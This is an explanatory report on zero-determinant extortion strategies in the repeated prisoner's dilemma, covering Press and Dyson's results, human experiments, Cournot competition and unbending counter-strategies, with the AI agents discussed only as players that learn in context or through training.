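# Extortion and long-run incentives in repeated interactions between AI agents

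## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the agents who play it

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, so each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves. The best-known example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have used since the 1950s mostly to study how self-interested players come to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that the game also allows a kind of extortion. A player can follow a simple rule that ties the two scores together, so the other player can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's score by more. This matters for AI agents that interact repeatedly, such as programs that set prices for rival shops.

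### A single round

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points a player earns, using the values most common in the literature.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

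In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, they earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the single-round game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

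Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. Here, players who take turns average 2.5 points each per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

"Cooperation" describes only how the two players treat each other. Press and Dyson mention cartel pricing as one behaviour the game models, and in a cartel the cooperators are sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense.

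### What repetition changes

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated, even though, in theory, they had no reason to. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium when both players know the fixed number of rounds in advance. Cooperation becomes a reasonable choice when neither player knows which round is the last.

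Researchers usually model the repeated game with a continuation probability, w, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−w), so w = 0.9 means ten rounds on average.

Suppose the other player cooperates until it meets a single defection and then defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Cooperating with it in every round brings an expected total of

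R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1−w).

Defecting now brings T once. From then on the other player always defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P in each round:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1−w).

Cooperation does at least as well when R/(1−w) ≥ T + wP/(1−w). Multiplying both sides by (1−w) gives R ≥ (1−w)T + wP, and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, which corresponds to an expected length of two rounds. At w = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At w = 0.3, defection is worth more, about 5.4 points to 4.3. Delaying defection does not help, because the comparison is the same in every round.

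*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) gives the same threshold for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, to resist a player who always defects. But because tit-for-tat forgives, a player can also exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, to collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation does at least as well as this pattern only when 3(1+w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat's milder punishment therefore needs a longer expected game to deter defection.

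Passing the threshold makes cooperation stable but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a "folk theorem" of game theory, which says that an indefinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every possible frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always. Repetition therefore creates gains above P for the players to share but does not determine how they share them. Extortion is one player's attempt to get the larger share.

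### Strategies that remember one round

A player with a memory-one strategy chooses its next move based only on the outcome of the last round. The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p1 to p4, one for each possible outcome, plus a probability p0 of cooperating in the first round. In the outcomes below, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected.

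| Strategy | Opening (p0) | After CC (p1) | After CD (p2) | After DC (p3) | After DD (p4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited researchers to submit programs for computer tournaments of the repeated game. It won the first tournament and also the second, in which all 63 entrants knew the results of the first.

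Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. In the simulations that Nowak and Sigmund described in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), it had two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. Once it defects against such a player, by accident or otherwise, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. It does badly against always-defect, where cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1, so it switches moves every round. It averages half a point per round while always-defect averages 3.

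No strategy is best against every opponent, and tit-for-tat has done worse in later tournaments. It finished fourteenth of fifty in the one that most closely copied Axelrod's set-up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the whole range of conditions. A claim that extortion benefits the player who uses it is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the opponent.

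### From two strategies to two scores

When both players use memory-one strategies, the game is a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are the possible outcomes of a round, CC, CD, DC and DD, with player X's move written first. X's probabilities are p1 to p4 and player Y's are q1 to q4, each numbered from that player's own point of view. An outcome that X sees as CD is DC to Y, so q2 and q3 swap places in the middle rows.

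| Last outcome | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p1·q1 | p1(1−q1) | (1−p1)q1 | (1−p1)(1−q1) |
| **CD** | p2·q3 | p2(1−q3) | (1−p2)q3 | (1−p2)(1−q3) |
| **DC** | p3·q2 | p3(1−q2) | (1−p3)q2 | (1−p3)(1−q2) |
| **DD** | p4·q4 | p4(1−q4) | (1−p4)q4 | (1−p4)(1−q4) |

Over a long game each outcome settles at some share of the rounds. Multiplying those shares by the payoffs gives each player's average score.

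The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a strategy with the cooperation probabilities (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0). It is one of the zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which force a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs whatever the other player does. This one is an extortioner with an extortion factor (χ) of 2, so its average gain above P is always twice the other player's. If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. The game moves from CC to DC with probability 1/8 and back with probability 3/8, so in the long run three quarters of the rounds are CC and one quarter are DC. The extortioner averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5 and the cooperator ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2.25. Their gains above P = 1 are 2.5 and 1.25, a ratio of two to one.

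Long-run shares describe a game that never ends. For a game in which each round is followed by another with probability w, Ichinose and Masuda weight each round's expected payoff by the chance that play reaches it, then multiply the sum by (1−w) to get an average per round. This gives early rounds more weight. When tit-for-tat plays always-defect in an endless game, both average 1, because tit-for-tat's single loss in the first round doesn't affect the long-run average. At w = 0.9, tit-for-tat averages 0.9 and always-defect averages 1.4.

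The opening move can also matter in an endless game. It has no effect on long-run average payoffs if both players' probabilities of cooperating are always strictly between 0 and 1, because every outcome can then still occur later. Tit-for-tat's probabilities are all 0 or 1. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round if both open with cooperation. If only one opens with defection, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each, and if both open with defection, they defect forever.

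### Three kinds of AI player

The mathematics above takes each player's strategy as given. For AI agents it matters whether the strategy can change, and when.

A *fixed policy* keeps the same rule throughout, however bad its results. The rule can still respond to the other player's moves, as tit-for-tat does in every round. Press and Dyson describe an extortioner who sets her strategy and then goes "to lunch".

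An *agent that adapts in context* changes its behaviour within a single interaction, based on the history available to it. For example, a language model that receives the record of earlier rounds in its prompt may cooperate for ten rounds, then stop because it has been earning less than the other player. Its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, do not change, so the adaptation is lost once the record is no longer in the prompt.

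An *agent whose weights are trained on the results* changes more slowly, but it carries the change into later games. Training favours whatever behaviour scored well. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) produced strategies in a similar way, using evolutionary and particle swarm algorithms, which both search by improving a whole set of candidates over many trials. They trained these strategies against more than 170 opponents, and each trained strategy then won standard tournaments against the full collection.

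The same system can be a different kind of agent at different times. The strategies of Harper and colleagues learned during training and were fixed afterwards. A language model in use may adapt within a conversation while its developer collects the results to train the next version. An extortioner playing such a model faces two learning processes, one within the conversation and one across versions, and a tactic that works on one may fail on the other.

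Press and Dyson make a different distinction, between players who adjust only to raise their own score and players with a "theory of mind", who recognise that the opponent may change its strategy in response to theirs. They call the former "evolutionary"; this report uses the term *naive learner*. Whether an agent adapts in context or through training, it can treat the other player as part of the environment or consider what its own behaviour will teach that player.

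### What it means to exploit an extortioner

People who disagree about whether an extortioner can itself be exploited often mean different things by "exploited". The word has at least three senses here, and a strategy can succeed in one sense but fail in another.

*Outscoring the extortioner* means finishing with more points than it does, which is impossible in a long game. The extortioner's gain above P is a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the target's gain, so if the target gains anything, the extortioner gains more. The target could finish ahead only if both players averaged less than P. With the standard payoffs, P is 1 and the players' combined score is at least 2 in every round, so they cannot both average less than 1. The target can at best tie at an average of 1 point each, which requires mutual defection in practically every round.

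*Making extortion costly* means holding the extortioner below what it would have earned by playing fairly. The target can do this and still score less than the extortioner, as happens when the same factor-2 extortioner plays against win-stay, lose-shift. Once mutual cooperation breaks down, it never returns, because win-stay, lose-shift cooperates again only after a round of mutual defection, when the extortioner is certain to defect. Solving the Markov chain gives CD in a quarter of the rounds, and DC and DD in three eighths each. The extortioner averages 2.25 and its opponent 1.625. Tit-for-tat in the extortioner's place would have averaged 3.

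Resisting also lowers the opponent's own score, by 0.625 points a round from the 2.25 it would have had by cooperating unconditionally, while the extortioner loses 1.25. Some strategies systematically reduce an extortioner's score in this way. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) gives the example of PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy found by particle swarm optimisation. An extortioner facing a fixed copy of PSO Gambler does best with an extortion factor of 1, which is an equal split, and loses more the further it raises the factor.

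*Changing the extortioner's strategy* means getting it to lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A target can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. This cannot work if the extortioner's policy is fixed. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) studies an extortioner that adjusts its own strategy to earn more, and concludes that an unbending opponent can steer such a player towards a fair offer because making one is in the player's own interest.

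An extortioner that gives way like this may do better than one that holds firm, because each player gets 3 points a round when both always cooperate. Which senses apply depends on the kind of AI player. A fixed extortioner can keep losing points to a stubborn opponent indefinitely, whereas one that learns can find from its own results that it should stop extorting.

One view is that extortion benefits the agent using it, because an opponent that pursues only its own score does best by giving in. Another is that, with enough opponents, greed loses the agent more than it gains. A third treats extortion as a stage in learning, in which agents that try to extort one another push each other into cooperating.

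## The case that extortion pays

Before 2012, researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lets one player impose an unfair division on the other. Press and Dyson showed that such strategies exist by writing each player's long-run average score as a ratio of determinants. A determinant is a number computed from a square table, which here contains cooperation probabilities and payoffs. One column depends only on the extortioner's strategy, so the extortioner can choose it to make a determinant zero whatever the target does. This step, which gives zero-determinant strategies their name, forces a straight-line relation between the two scores.

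In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) credits Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund with a later proof that uses little more than addition to establish the same result.

### How one player fixes the relation between two scores

Call the extortioner X and the target Y. In any given round, let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the probabilities of CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move first. X cooperates in the first two outcomes, so its chance of cooperating in this round is v1 + v2. Its chance of cooperating in the next round is p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. From one round to the next, X's chance of cooperating therefore changes by

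(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4.

Now add these changes over a long game. Each round's chance of cooperating enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is the difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1 however long the game. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives the average change, which tends to zero. If v1 to v4 now stand for the long-run shares of the four outcomes, then

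(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

The equation means that over a long game X starts and stops cooperating about equally often, because the two counts can never differ by more than one.

The argument holds whatever rule Y follows, even one that changes every round. Press and Dyson proved the case of a changing rule separately, because they had wondered whether a target could escape by switching strategies faster than the game reaches a steady state. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) calls the equation Akin's lemma and extends it to players who remember several rounds.

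X's next step is to choose the four numbers that multiply the shares. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) interprets them as the speed at which X changes its chance of cooperating. X sets each one equal to

φ × [(X's payoff − P) − χ × (Y's payoff − P)],

using the payoffs from the outcome in question. Here χ is the extortion factor and φ is a small positive number that scales the response. The equation then becomes φ times the same expression in average payoffs, and it must equal zero. Since φ is not zero,

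(X's average − P) = χ × (Y's average − P).

Written out for the four outcomes, the strategy is

p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
p2 = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
p3 = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
p4 = 0.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four probabilities of cooperating become 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0. All four must lie between 0 and 1, so φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3 the limit is 1/13, and Press and Dyson used half of that, 1/26, in their example.

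| Last outcome | X's gain above P | Y's gain above P | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Multiplied by 1/26 | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| **CD** | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **DC** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds the change to 1 if X has just cooperated and to 0 if it has just defected. The resulting strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), doesn't look especially hostile. X usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, half the time after Y exploits it, and about a quarter of the time after it exploits Y. It never cooperates after mutual defection.

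If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur in the long run. The game moves from CC to DC with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. X averages 41/11, about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, about 1.91. Their gains above P are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If Y always defects, X eventually defects too and never cooperates again, so both average 1.

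The choice of φ does not affect these averages. It scales both switching probabilities equally, so a larger φ makes X switch more often without changing the share of rounds it spends in each outcome. The factor-2 extortioner with probabilities (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0) comes from the same formula with φ = 1/16. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat, the fair member of the same family. Press and Dyson suggest that tit-for-tat's fame may have led people to expect every strategy that links the two scores to be fair.

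X can also use this method to fix Y's average payoff at any level from P to R, by leaving its own payoff out of the formula. For example, a player using (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) keeps the other player's average at exactly 2. Against constant defection, this player cooperates a quarter of the time, which gives the defector ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. Against constant cooperation, it cooperates two thirds of the time, which gives the cooperator ⅔ × 3 = 2. X cannot fix its own score in this way, because the only strategy that satisfies the equations is (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives X no control since it repeats its first move forever.

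### How much an extortioner can demand

An extortioner can enforce any factor above 1, but the target gains less from cooperating as the factor rises. The table shows the average payoffs when the target always cooperates, which are the most either player can get for a given factor.

| Extortion factor (χ) | Extortioner's average | Target's average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
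| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

The target loses more than the extortioner gains. At an extortion factor (χ) of 3, the extortioner earns 0.73 more per round than it would under steady mutual cooperation, and the target earns 1.09 less. Raising χ also brings diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 3 adds 0.73 to the extortioner's score, but going from 3 to 10 adds only another 0.40. As χ approaches infinity, the target's score approaches 1 point whether it cooperates or defects, so its reason to cooperate disappears. Press and Dyson conclude that the need to leave the target some incentive limits the extortioner's greed.

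### Why a naive learner gives in

A naive learner faces no dilemma against a fixed extortioner, because any change that raises the learner's score also raises the extortioner's by χ times as much.

If a target facing the factor-3 extortioner cooperates with the same probability in every round, the target's results improve steadily as that probability rises.

| Target cooperates in | Extortioner cooperates in | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
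|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In any single round, the target would score higher by defecting. But cooperating makes the extortioner more likely to cooperate later, which gains the target more points than it gives up.

The least obvious step is the first one, when the target always defects and the extortioner never offers to cooperate. If the target now cooperates occasionally after mutual defection and otherwise keeps defecting, it loses one point per offer, because it earns 0 instead of 1. The extortioner responds by cooperating with probability 7/26 and then continues with probability 1/2 each round, so its cooperation lasts two rounds on average. The target therefore collects the temptation payoff, which is 4 points above P, for an average of 7/13 of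 a round per offer. Its net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13, or about 1.15 points per offer. The extortioner gains 45/13, three times as much.

Press and Dyson's formula for this first gain contains the factor T + S − 2P, so the gain's sign depends on the payoffs. With the standard values, the factor is 3. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.8 instead of 1, the factor would be −0.6, and a target that started from constant defection and changed its strategy in small steps would have no reason to begin cooperating.

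Press and Dyson simulated the rest of the path to full cooperation by setting a factor-5 extortioner against a target that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score. They plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily the target could change each of its four probabilities. In all ten, the target ended at full cooperation, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. The same happened in a much larger number of unplotted runs. They acknowledged that they had no proof that a target could always reach full cooperation through steady improvement.

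Chen and Zinger later supplied a proof for some repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which future rounds count as much as present ones. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to games in which future payoffs count for less. They define an adapting path as a sequence of strategies in which each earns the target more than the last, ending only when no further improvement is possible. They prove that every such path leads to unconditional cooperation.

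Their proof examines how the target's expected payoff changes with each of its five probabilities. Raising its chance of cooperating after any of the four outcomes never lowers its payoff. Raising its chance of cooperating in the first round sometimes does, because an early sacrifice matters more when the future is discounted more heavily. But once the other four probabilities have risen as far as is useful, cooperating in the first round also raises its payoff. At the end of the path, a target facing an extortioner cooperates in the first round and after every round in which it cooperated. Its strategy may still vary in how it responds to its own defections, but this has no effect because it never defects.

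The theorem requires T + S > 2P, the same condition that makes the first step worthwhile. It also assumes that the extortioner never changes its strategy and that the target can compare expected payoffs without error. A real learner must estimate those payoffs from a limited number of noisy games, and the theorem does not bound how many games this takes.

### The ultimatum and the need for commitment

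A target that understands the extortioner's strategy can treat it as an ultimatum and refuse to cooperate until the demand falls. At χ = 3, the target loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner then switches to fair play, the target earns 3 points a round instead of 1.91, a gain of 1.09. The target therefore recovers its losses if fair play lasts at least five sixths as long as the refusal did.

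The extortioner also has a reason to compromise. It earns 1 point a round while the target refuses, but could earn 3 by switching to tit-for-tat and restoring cooperation. A target that knows this can expect the extortioner to give way, so the threat works only if the extortioner cannot change its strategy and the target knows it cannot.

This is why Dyson summed up the winning strategy as going to lunch, according to Edge's page *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. Press and Dyson recommend leaving the strategy in place if the target is a naive learner. If the target has a theory of mind, they recommend watching for signs of refusal and perhaps lowering χ. Doing so weakens the threat, because a target that expects the extortioner to be watching has more reason to refuse. A target can also commit first, by adopting a fixed strategy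 that punishes unequal demands, and much of the case against extortion depends on that possibility.

Press and Dyson also consider two players who both know about zero-determinant strategies. The players can agree that each will fix the other's average score at 3. Neither can then raise its own score by defecting, because the other player's strategy alone determines it, and each can punish the other for breaking the agreement. On their account, extortion works best when only one player knows about these strategies.

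### Strategies that no opponent can outscore

An extortioner that meets resistance may earn little, but it still does not fall behind. Wang and Lin (2017), in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for every memory-one strategy with this property. They call a strategy invincible if no opponent ever has a higher long-run average than the player using it. Apart from a few special cases, a strategy is invincible exactly when

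p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1.

Both players earn the same in CC and in DD, so only CD and DC can make their scores differ. Akin shows that Y's average exceeds X's by (v2 − v3)(T − S). X therefore does not fall behind if it exploits Y at least as often as Y exploits it (v3 ≥ v2).

The first condition, p4 = 0, comes from playing against always-defect. A player that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection keeps giving always-defect the temptation payoff and never receives it in return.

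The second condition comes from an opponent that cooperates only after mutual defection. After DD, the opponent cooperates and X defects, giving X one round of DC. The opponent then defects until mutual defection returns. X cooperates in the next round with probability p3, and after each round in which X is exploited, it cooperates again with probability p2. The opponent therefore exploits X in p3/(1 − p2) rounds on average before the cycle restarts. X breaks even or better only if this average is at most 1, which means p2 + p3 ≤ 1.

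The telescoping equation shows that the two conditions are also sufficient. With p4 = 0 it becomes

p3v3 = (1 − p1)v1 + (1 − p2)v2.

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so p3v3 is at least (1 − p2)v2. The second condition makes 1 − p2 at least as large as p3, so p3v3 is at least p3v2. If p3 is above zero, v3 must be at least v2. If p3 is zero, v2 must also be zero unless p2 = 1. A player with p2 = 1 and p3 = 0 satisfies both conditions but cooperates forever with an opponent that exploits it.

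For an extortioner with the standard payoffs, p2 + p3 = 1 − 3φ(χ − 1), which is always below 1, so every extortioner is invincible. With other payoffs, the 3 becomes T + S − 2P, and the guarantee fails if that quantity is negative. Both players can then average less than P, in which case the extortioner falls χ times as far below P as the target does.

Half of all memory-one strategies with p4 = 0 are invincible, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect, so an invincible strategy can still score poorly. Wang and Lin report that when Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's tournament with zero-determinant strategies added, a factor-2 extortioner won more head-to-head matches than any strategy except always-defect but had the second-lowest average score. Whether extortion pays therefore depends on whether the target gives in, and that depends on how real players behave.

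### Extortion against people

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 256 students at Zhejiang University. In an earlier experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, a generous program earned more from human players than an extortionate one. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because the participants played only 60 rounds and did not know that their opponent was a computer.

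The new experiment varied both features. Each student played either 60 or 500 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, and the researchers told half of the students that the opponent was a fixed computer program. This made eight groups of 32. After the planned number of rounds, each further round had a 10% chance of being the last, so students could not plan around a known ending. They received cash in proportion to their scores and had pen and paper to record the moves.

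The extortionate program used χ = 3 with φ at its upper limit of 1/13. It opened with defection, then cooperated with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation, 0.538 after it had exploited the student, and 0 after the student had exploited it or both had defected. The generous program opened with cooperation. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation or after it had exploited the student, and cooperated with probability 0.182 after the student had exploited it and 0.364 after mutual defection. Its shortfall from 3 points was three times the student's. Against a student who always cooperated, the extortionate program would average 3.73 points and the generous one 3.

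| Condition | Which program earned more | Students' cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds, told | Extortionate (2.943 against 2.263) | Rose |
| 60 rounds, told | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 rounds, not told | Generous | Fell |
| 60 rounds, not told | Generous | No clear trend |

Extortion won only when students knew they were playing a computer and had a long time to learn. In that condition, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the whole game, they cooperated about as often with the extortioner (68%) as with the generous program (65%). The extortioner's score rose to 3.127 points per round in the last 60 rounds, significantly above the 3 points per round from steady mutual cooperation.

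These results support Press and Dyson's prediction about the direction of learning, but the extortioner's profits were modest. It averaged 2.943 points per round over 500 rounds, slightly less than each of two steady cooperators would earn. It finished about 28 points behind such a cooperator, and at the pace of the last 60 rounds it would have needed more than 200 further rounds to catch up. Extortion earned more than generosity partly because students defected against the generous program in about a third of the rounds, and that program takes most of the loss from any defection. Wang and colleagues did not test tit-for-tat, so the experiment does not show whether a fair but firm program would have earned more than either of these programs.

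Students also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Half of the extortionate programs in the told, 500-round condition averaged more than 3 points. Some students never became more cooperative, either because they had not worked out that cooperating would raise their scores or because they were unwilling to accept the terms.

Knowing that the opponent was a computer may have mattered for two reasons. Wang and colleagues emphasise fairness, since people are less likely to demand fair treatment from a machine than from another person. The other possible reason is commitment, since a student who knows that the opponent is a fixed program also knows that refusing will not change its behaviour. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because students learned both facts from the same instruction, and Wang and colleagues list play against a human with a fixed strategy as an open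 question. If fairness is the main reason, extortion should work better for machines than for people. If commitment is the main reason, anyone who can credibly adopt a fixed rule could use extortion, including a dominant firm or a government agency, which are both examples from Wang and colleagues. They also suggest that firms might build such strategies into products that use artificial intelligence.

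### Firms that choose how much to produce

The prisoner's dilemma allows only two moves, but firms usually have many. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025) examines payoff control in Cournot competition, a standard economic model where several firms choose how much of the same product to make and the price falls as total output rises.

In their numerical example, the price is 2 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If two firms each make 1/3 of a unit, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns a profit of 0.111. If they collude and make 1/4 each, they earn 0.125 each at their customers' expense. If one makes 1/3 while the other makes 1/4, the first earns 0.139 and the second earns 0.104. With only these two outputs available, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which collusion is the cooperative move, and all of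 Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies exist.

Extortionate strategies disappear when firms can choose any output up to a maximum. Ueda and colleagues studied strategies that switch between two output levels, with probabilities that depend on the previous round. These strategies can force a rising straight-line relation between a firm's profit and its rivals' average profit, but only with a slope of 1 or less. None of them is extortionate, and none can fix the rivals' average profit at a chosen level.

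The reason is that a rival can do much more damage than a player in the prisoner's dilemma can. Suppose a firm wants its average profit to be three times its rival's. The rival can produce at full capacity in every round and drive the price to zero, so that each firm loses its production costs. To maintain the three-to-one relation, the first firm would have to lose three times as much as its rival, but the rival is already losing as much as any firm can. The full proof also covers relations measured from profit levels other than zero. Ueda and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to strategies that use more than two output levels, but they have not proved it.

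The strategy with a factor of 1 does exist, and it guarantees a firm the same average profit as its rivals. Ueda and colleagues simulated it against one adapting rival, which could choose only between producing 1/4 and 1/3. The rival learned to produce 1/4 in every round, which they describe as promoting collusion. That describes the rival's behaviour better than the market outcome, because the controlling firm produces 1/2 in most rounds. Total output is therefore usually 3/4, more than the 2/3 that two ordinary competitors would produce, and the price is lower. In about 3% of rounds the controlling firm floods the market, which brings its own average profit down to its rival's. Each firm averages a profit of about 0.054, less than half of what it would earn under ordinary competition.

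With two adapting rivals, the strategy no longer led them to restrict output. Each earned about 0.040 on average, although both would have earned about 0.050 by always choosing the collusive quantity. The strategy links the controlling firm's profit only to its rivals' average profit, so each rival could still gain at the other's expense, and both learned to produce more in most rounds.

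## The case that extortion defeats itself

An extortioner does better than a fair player only when the other player gives in. A naive learner has reason to give in, but an extortioner also meets players with fixed strategies. If extortion is successful enough for others to copy it, a growing share of those players will be extortioners.

### When two extortioners meet

If X extorts with factor χ and Y with factor χ′, X's strategy makes X's gain above P equal to χ times Y's gain, and Y's strategy makes Y's gain χ′ times X's. X's gain must therefore equal χ × χ′ times itself. Since both factors are greater than one, both gains must be zero, so each player averages P, which is 1 point a round.

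When two extortioners play each other, neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so cooperation ends for good the first time both defect in the same round. If two copies of the factor-3 extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) start by cooperating, this happens after about seven rounds on average.

This limits how common extortion can become. Imagine a large population in which players meet at random and everyone either always cooperates or uses the factor-3 strategy. An extortioner averages 3.73 against a cooperator but only 1 against another extortioner, while a cooperator averages 3 against another cooperator and 1.91 against an extortioner. Extortioners do better than cooperators while they are rare. Once they make up four ninths of the population, both types average 2.52, which is less than the 3 points everyone would earn without extortion. This mixture is not stable, because a newcomer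 that always defects would average 3.22.

### Strategies that make an equal split the best demand

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns most by being fair. An extortioner can adjust two numbers in its strategy, the extortion factor χ and the scaling number φ. Chen and Fu call an opponent's strategy unbending if it meets two conditions:

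- The extortioner's average payoff does not depend on φ.
- The extortioner's average payoff falls whenever χ rises.

The first condition matters because φ changes the size of the two players' gains against many opponents, though it never changes the ratio between those gains. Without this condition, an extortioner could recover some of its losses by adjusting φ.

Chen and Fu found four classes of memory-one strategies that meet the first condition. Only some strategies in each class also meet the second condition. In the table, q1 to q4 are the target's probabilities of cooperating, numbered from its own point of view.

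| Class | Form | Examples and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | q1 = 1 and q3 = 0 | PSO Gambler (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205) |
| **B** | q2 = q3 = 0 | Unbending only if T + S < 2P |
| **C** | q1 = q2 = q3 | Slightly error-prone versions of a player that cooperates unless both have just defected |
| **D** | q4 = 1 − 3q1 + 2(q2 + q3), with the standard payoffs | Generous strategies |

Every ZD strategy satisfies the equation for class D. Its unbending members are the ZD strategies that are more generous than an extortioner, including the generous program that Wang and colleagues used in their experiment.

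The simplest example of extortion backfiring is a target that plays a generous strategy. Suppose the target's strategy keeps its own shortfall from 3 points at twice the extortioner's. The extortioner's strategy keeps its own gain above 1 point at χ times the target's. Each rule is a straight line relating the two players' average scores, so the scores must lie where the lines cross. At χ = 3, the extortioner averages 2.2 and the target 1.4. Their gains above 1 are then 1.2 and 0.4, and their shortfalls from 3 are 0.8 and 1.6, as the two rules require. Raising χ moves the crossing point down the target's line, so both players earn less.

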